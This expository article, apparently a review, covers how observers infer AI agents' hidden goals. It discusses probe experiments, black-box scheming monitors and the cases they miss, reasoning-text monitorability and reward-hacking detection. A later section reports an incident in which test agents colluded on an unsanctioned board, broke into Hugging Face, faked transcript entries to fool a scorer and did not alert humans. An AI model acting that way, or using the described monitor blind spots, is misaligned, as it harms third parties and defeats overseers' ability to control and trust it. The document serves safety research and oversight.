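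The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs, even though its instructions explained what keys and doors did. Only about 3% of its moves departed from a shortest route, but 75% of those went towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not always suppress the association. An observer might instead conclude that this agent had an unassigned goal of collecting keys. If an agent with that goal would always pick up a key, then seeing a pickup raises the odds of the goal by a factor of only $1/0.17$, or about 6. The 75% is harder to interpret because a random wrong move would often go towards the key as well, and the researchers did not run the same grid without the key to find out how often.

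Arghal and colleagues did include such a control in another test. They built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them, then ran the agent on matching grids with no key. With the key present, the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs, and the paths it took with and without the key often differed. They conclude that the key biased the choice of route, but they don't report how often the agent took that route when the key was absent, which would show the size of the bias. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

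The agent took the key much more often when the key was on a shortest route than in the grid with the missing door. The grids differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a way to tell an attraction from a goal, since an agent should be willing to take extra steps to get something it wants. In the invented run, the file name salaries.xlsx might attract an agent as the key did, even if the agent has no use for pay figures.

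### What internal activations added

An agent may also move away from the goal while trying to reach it, because it has misjudged where the goal is. Arghal and colleagues investigated this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). Their probe took the activations from just before the model began to reason and predicted what was in each square of the grid.

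On 11 by 11 grids, the best probe labelled 75.7% of the map's squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but missed much of the detail of the walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

Someone who saw only the moves would have counted all of these as departures from the goal. The activations suggest that many were attempts to reach the goal using a mistaken map of the grid. Some of the agreement between the moves and the decoded map must be coincidence, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. Overall, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, which Arghal and colleagues attribute to the blur.

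The activations also contained some information about what the agent would do next. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move correctly in 66.5% of cases, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% by chance. Longer plans were much harder to predict, and the probe got all of the next five moves right in at most 7.3% of cases. Both these five-move predictions and the maps were more accurate with activations from before the reasoning, so reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode but other information harder.

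A probe can find information that the model does not use. To test whether the model used the maps, the researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the agent's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing activations in a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The maps are therefore good evidence of what a reader can extract from the model, but weaker evidence of what caused its moves.

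Arghal and colleagues trained these probes on the ordinary task, without keys, so their results do not show whether the agent represented the useless key as something to obtain. An equivalent test for the invented run would probe the activations just before event 2 for "budget.xlsx". If the probe indicated that the agent believed it was about to open that file, a misclick would become a much more likely explanation. The grid has no equivalent of a misclick, because a command to go left always moves the agent left unless there is a wall.

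### How to build a monitor that sees only actions

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, returned to assigned objectives, but in software tasks. They wanted a monitor to recognise scheming, which they define as pursuing misaligned goals while actively deceiving people about it. Each monitor is a prompted language model that reads a finished run with the reasoning text removed, including the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the results. It gives the run a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

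Real examples of scheming are scarce, so the researchers had language models generate 2,000 runs from a written definition of it, which they call a constitution. Half of the runs showed scheming. In one of the scheming runs, the user asks an agent to compare two AI models on a safety test. The agent finds duplicate questions in the test, keeps the easier version of each, and tells the user it has improved the data quality.

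Some generated runs did not show the intended behaviour, so Storf and colleagues used another model to filter them out. They told this model what the agent had secretly planned, so it only had to check whether the agent had done it. Without that information, the model would have had to look for signs of scheming and would have discarded the examples it failed to recognise, which are the ones most useful for developing a monitor. The researchers used the remaining runs to choose among 15 prompts and three models.

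The researchers collected 7,500 runs in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in real software environments through commands and other tool calls. In half of these runs, the agent also received a secret side task, such as forwarding confidential emails while arranging a meeting. The researchers deleted that instruction from the record before giving the record to the monitor. A program, not a language model, checked whether the agent had completed the side task.

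### What the monitor's score means

The choice of threshold determines both how many scheming runs a monitor catches and how many innocent ones it flags. Storf and colleagues average over the thresholds that cause few false alarms. If $r(f)$ is the recall when a share $f$ of innocent runs raises an alarm, their measure is

$$\text{partial AUROC}=\frac{1}{0.2}\int_0^{0.2} r(f)\,df$$

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.1 because its $r(f)=f$. The best monitors chosen on the two sets of generated runs scored 0.853 and 0.866, which means they caught about 86% of the scheming runs, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 20%.

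That is a strong result for monitors that learned only from invented examples. But it is an average over false-alarm rates up to 20%, so it does not show how the monitors would do near the bottom of that range. A monitor for rare objectives would have to work there, because at higher rates most of its alerts would be wrong, as most of DeAction's were when misaligned steps were rare. The ten-point scale at least lets the owner choose a strict threshold. In a comparison on generated runs, a monitor based on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.27 when it answered only yes or no, and 0.91 with the scale.

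The test also left out many difficult cases. Storf and colleagues excluded the runs in which the agent was given a side task but did not complete it, about 49% of all runs with a side task, because they could not tell whether the agent had tried and failed or had ignored the instruction. A deployed monitor would have to judge such runs, and a failed attempt could be the first sign of a hidden objective.

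The researchers read the monitors' explanations to see what evidence they had used. Successful monitors noticed needlessly complicated code and differences between what the agent told the user and what it did. Sometimes the agent revealed its intent in a comment, for instance by mentioning that a change should be subtle. The monitors missed runs in which the agent disclosed a suspicious action and gave it a harmless explanation, as in the safety-test example. They also missed actions with a plausible technical reason, and scheming that looked like an eager assistant doing more than it was asked.

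Refining the prompts further did not generally help. Even when the researchers chose and refined a prompt on 1,000 runs from the same environments as the test, it scored only 0.81, so the generated examples were probably not the main obstacle. The researchers suggest that monitoring may be inherently limited without access to the model's reasoning or activations.

A click trace would give such a monitor less evidence. The monitor would need screenshots to interpret the clicks, and because an agent that clicks writes less code, it would leave suspicious comments less often.

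### The value of reasoning text

Storf and colleagues also compared monitors with and without the agent's reasoning text. The text helped when the agent mentioned the side task in its reasoning but its tool calls contained no sign of it. They give no figures for the improvement. They left the reasoning out of their main tests because it may be inaccurate, unreadable or unavailable.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) claims that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors did better still when they had full access to the model's outputs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small models that process text by passing it repeatedly through the same layers. Monitors that read only the actions again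 did much worse than monitors that read only the reasoning or all of the messages.

Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* that reasoning text can omit a side task that the agent carries out. How much a monitor should trust reasoning that mentions no side task depends on how often this happens. Suppose that agents with a hidden objective mention it in four runs out of five, and agents without one never do. A run with no mention then cuts the odds of a hidden objective to a fifth of what they were. If agents with a hidden objective mention it in only one run out of five, a run with no mention cuts the odds only to four fifths of what they were.

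BLIND-ACT, which used graphical interfaces, showed a different benefit of reading an agent's reasoning. Its judge could find intentions there that the agent lacked the skill to carry out. In the invented run, a line such as "check whether the March sheet is in the other workbook" just before event 2 would suggest that the agent was searching. If the reasoning did not mention the choice of file, the observer would have only the screenshots and the events.

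### Reconstructing what training taught a model

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover the objective behind a model's answers in general, whereas a monitor judges one run at a time. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's preferences and a language model is then trained to score highly on it. The language model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. For example, it may write longer answers because they happen to score well.

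Their method compares the language model from before this training with the one from after it. For each prompt $x$, they take one answer from the trained model and several from the earlier one. A separate network $R$ gives every answer $\tau$ a score and learns to pick out the trained model's answer. It assigns answer $i$ the probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R(x,\tau_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,\tau_j)}}$$

To do well, the network has to give high scores to whatever the training encouraged. In tests where the original reward model was available, the reconstructed scores correlated with the true rewards at 0.89 or higher. Beigi and colleagues then split each score into contributions from separate features and looked for features that were unusually prominent in known cases of reward hacking. These features identified hacked answers with over 90% precision.

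They acknowledge that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and aim only for one that explains how the model changed. That suits an auditor who wants to know what went wrong in training. The comparison would not reveal an objective that the model already had, because both sets of answers would reflect it equally. The search for problematic features also starts from examples of the problem, so it would help less with an objective that nobody suspected.

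Beigi and colleagues worked only with text answers. An auditor could try a similar comparison with action traces by giving both versions of a model the same desktop tasks. If the trained version opened salaries.xlsx much more often, the training probably encouraged something that led to this, but the cause could be curiosity about pay or less accurate clicking. Clicks would also be harder to compare than answers, because the two versions would see different screens after their first difference, and the auditor would have to compare whole runs.

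### Changing the desktop around salaries.xlsx

Moving salaries.xlsx to see whether the agent still opens it would follow the same design as the useless-key experiment. Arghal and colleagues kept the task the same, changed one feature of the grid and watched whether the agent's behaviour changed. They also rotated and reflected their grids and found no significant difference in performance, which makes it unlikely that the agent was following a habit such as preferring to go right. They doubt that Amin and Singh's guarantee would hold for language-model agents, because it requires, among other things, that the agent generalise perfectly to new environments. Even without that guarantee, an experimenter can learn something from a few changes.

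Each change in the table below distinguishes between at least two of the explanations. The agent's task is always to export the March sheet of budget.xlsx.

| Change to the desktop or the instruction | If event 2 was a misclick | If the agent was searching | If it wanted to see the salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a harmless workbook just below budget.xlsx and move salaries.xlsx far down the list | It opens the harmless workbook about as often as it used to open salaries.xlsx | It may open either | It opens salaries.xlsx in the new place |
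| Tell the agent that no other workbook is relevant | It still sometimes opens the file below budget.xlsx | It mostly stops opening other files | It still opens salaries.xlsx |
| Leave salaries.xlsx where it was but rename it archive.xlsx | It still sometimes opens the file | It may still open the file | It stops, unless it knows what the file contains |

Some invented rates show how much these tests could achieve. Suppose that after event 2 an observer thinks it 90% likely that the agent misclicks, 9% likely that it searches, and 1% likely that it wants to see the salaries. In the original layout, an agent that misclicks opens salaries.xlsx in 10% of runs, one that searches opens it in 50%, and one that wants to see the salaries always opens it. If the agent opened the file in two more runs of that layout, the probability that it wanted to see the salaries would rise to 24%.

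Suppose the experimenter instead moves the file, as in the first row. An agent that misclicks would open it in one run out of 200. An agent that searches would now have two other workbooks to choose from and might open salaries.xlsx in one run out of four. If the agent opens the file in its new place, the three probabilities become 12%, 61% and 27%. This result nearly rules out a misclick but makes a search the most likely explanation.

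For the next run, the experimenter keeps the new layout and adds the instruction from the second row. If an agent that searches would then open salaries.xlsx in only one run out of 50, and this agent opens it again, the probability that it wanted to see the salaries rises to about 95%, compared with 24% after the two repeats of the original layout. If the agent had opened the harmless workbook instead of salaries.xlsx, a misclick would have become a more likely explanation.

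The calculation leaves out an agent that is merely drawn to the file's name, as GPT-OSS-20B seems to have been drawn to the key. Such an agent would pass the same tests as one that wanted the salaries. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could put the file several folders away and see whether the agent still sought it out. If it did so in most runs, its behavior would be hard to explain by attraction to the name alone.

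The invented rates also assume that an agent that wants to see the salaries always looks, so a run in which it doesn't look would rule out that goal completely. That assumption is too strong, because the agent might recognise the test and leave the file alone. Small changes, such as moving one workbook, make the test harder to recognise because the file list still looks ordinary.

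## Investigations of agents in real use

After a real incident, investigators have no assigned motive to check their guesses about an agent's goals against. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used commands instead of clicks, but they left unusually full records. People who studied the incident disagreed about what the agents had wanted.

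The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Each task names a target program and a vulnerability, and the agent has to retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove that it got in. The instructions permitted agents to use only the named vulnerability. The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

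### What the security alerts revealed

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by "an autonomous AI agent". The company did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble in late May, when one of its teams noticed some disallowed internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a software repository as a message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI says in its technical report that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not recognize the significance of these messages at the time. Another alert came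 on 19 July, but it did not point to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

The alerts and stored files eventually showed whose agents had broken in, but they gave little indication of why.

### Two reasons for the same download

On 9 July, one agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records of another model's attempts at a similar test. These records might contain answers or show how the scoring software decides whether an attempt passes. An agent could use the same commands to get the dataset for either purpose.

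An observer who saw only the commands would have to rely on prior expectations, which favour the explanation that the agents were looking for answers. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind these models, it found that most cheating consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in version histories. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI also reported in August that they looked for solutions online.

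METR reached a different conclusion from the messages on the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and reasoning text. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. They did not submit it, because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the named vulnerability. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible. The agents still needed a way to fool the scorer, and they hoped to find clues in other agents' runs.

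METR says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. METR had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason they expressed.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
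| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two tags. The AI system also chose a main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check the tags carefully, and it warns that these two motives were often hard to separate. Many agents had no clear plan and joined in the hope of finding something useful.

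The two organisations' accounts therefore differ less than they appear to. They may also describe different agents, since OpenAI's statement is about cheating in the evaluations generally, while METR's tags cover only agents that joined the attack in one hour.

The agents posted their messages by issuing commands, so an action-only monitor could have learned more than it could from the downloads alone. By 10 July, the day before the main attack, most messages on the board were about ways to trick the scorer. If the monitor could read them, it would have had good evidence of what the group was working on, but less evidence of what each agent wanted from Hugging Face. Agents that work by clicking would probably leave much less such text.

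### What the agents believed

An agent could also attack a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the test. Its commands might look the same as those of an agent that knows the company is not part of the test. METR scanned between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs of how the agents saw the attack, and found none that had decided it was an intended part of the task. Many wrote that it was out of scope. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

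The agents were wrong about the scorer, however. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had generated. The agents instead spent days on other schemes and attacked another company. Their reasoning text supports a simple explanation, that they wanted to pass but had a false belief about how. An observer who assumed they knew the generated flag was enough would probably conclude instead that they wanted something other than a pass.

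Bellot and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that an agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions were correct in the original environment. These agents got their belief from the research paper on ExploitGym, but the version they were tested on worked differently.

One of the main coordinators also hoped to find the target programs on Hugging Face's systems, so that the agents could replace them with easier ones. It assigned other agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that cared about Hugging Face only as a way to pass the test would behave this way. But the coordinator's transcript ends shortly afterwards, and METR acknowledges that it may just have run out of budget.

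### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. For example, an agent could set up a script to post information about the scorer to the board after the agent had submitted its work and shut down, so only other agents could benefit.

This sacrifice looks like strong evidence of a second goal, since an agent that gives up something for a goal is more likely to have that goal than one that only takes a detour. The reasoning text weakens the evidence, because it shows that one agent thought it was giving up much less than its commands alone would suggest. That agent had a very large remaining budget and worried that it would forfeit its chance of passing, but it agreed after others urged it to go ahead. It had already seen a flag obtained in a forbidden way, so it expected the scorer to disqualify it and judged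 that it had little to lose.

Agents may also have been following orders, since requests from others on the board could have looked like instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to improvised channels. In their reasoning, though, agents often said they wanted to help their peers or the "collective". If that was a goal in its own right, it would count as a hidden objective, because no user had assigned it and the agents did not tell any human about it. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people to what was going on, and none of them tried.

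### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the record. At least 96 transcripts contain commands or results that an agent faked. For example, a transcript might show one command when the agent had run another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

Altered records are a problem for any method that infers goals from a trace, because the method has to assume that the recorded events took place. Even someone who detects the tampering can infer the wrong motive. Whenever agents explained the tampering in the cases METR saw, they said that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, though an observer would reasonably suspect them of hiding from their human overseers. Agents rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, and when they did, the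 reasoning was weak. The clearest examples concerned outsiders, as when an agent gave a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

The agents made no apparent attempt to falsify their reasoning text, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR isn't sure why. The lack of apparent falsification makes the reasoning somewhat more credible as evidence, but an agent can still omit a motive, as seen in the controlled comparisons with assigned side tasks.

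### The investigators' access and incentives

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not clearly report that an agent had acted deceptively. METR worries that this may have made its picture of the agents' reasoning too charitable.

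OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the message board, so the investigators had no comparison group of agents that received the same tasks but never found the board. They therefore could not measure how much a particular motive raised the chance of joining.

OpenAI's report partly fills this gap. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents did not choose their tasks, so this is good evidence that being stuck led them to the board. It doesn't show what they wanted from Hugging Face, because a stuck agent has reason both to look for answers and to study the scorer.

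OpenAI and METR also both had an interest in how the events were described. OpenAI was explaining its own failure and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also says that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions.

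The investigators could not test their explanation by experiment, because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model. An obvious test would have been to tell the agents that the scorer checked only the flag. If the agents wanted to pass, they would probably have submitted the flag and left Hugging Face alone.

In a related experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness used in its public products. This suggests the behaviour depended heavily on the setting, but the experiment changed several things at once. It also cannot distinguish an agent that accepts the limits from one that behaves well because it expects someone to be watching, which is again the problem of observational equivalence.

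Training also provides evidence about where the behaviour came from. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent took control of the underlying system and changed the time, and OpenAI says the model received a reward in cases like this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may therefore have been repeating a learned response to a blocked task, with no particular interest in the company.

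METR did not investigate this training history. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover it and to examine whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Making one run readable

Most people who want to know what an agent did have only one run to examine and no investigators to help them. Peng and Li (*What Did It Actually Do?*, 2026) interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that can work with files, run commands and use a browser on its owner's computer. Many knew such agents were risky but could not say what one might have changed. They wanted a way to check afterwards, as well as warnings beforehand.

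In response, Peng and Li designed an interface called AgentTrace, which has five views of a finished run:

- a timeline of the agent's steps;
- the files, settings, accounts and other resources it touched;
- the permissions under which it acted;
- the provenance of each action, meaning the instruction, web page or earlier step that led to it;
- the changes that remain after the run.

They tested a mock-up with 12 other people. Each person examined three scenarios, both in AgentTrace and as an ordinary chat summary with a simplified log. The agent set up a Python project in the first scenario, installed a third-party add-on in the second, and automated a task on the local computer in the third. It completed this last task but left a background process running.

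| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about the run answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for planning a clean-up, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

These are large improvements for such a small group. But the questions were about things AgentTrace was designed to display, such as modified settings and lasting changes, and the simplified log may have left some of them out. The improvement could therefore come as much from the extra information as from how AgentTrace organises it. Participants' average confidence in judging whether the agent had acted safely also rose, from 3.1 to 5.4 out of 7. Peng and Li do not report whether the more confident participants were also more accurate.

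Some participants found the provenance view less intuitive than the others, particularly when they had to distinguish the user's intention from the agent's own planning. Interpreting event 2 of the invented run requires that distinction. AgentTrace could list salaries.xlsx among the files the agent touched, and the timeline could show when. But filling in the provenance would require knowing why the agent double-clicked there. If the software simply linked the action to the user's request, a deliberate look at the salaries would seem like part of the export. Peng and Li did not test whether people could tell an accidental action from a deliberate one.
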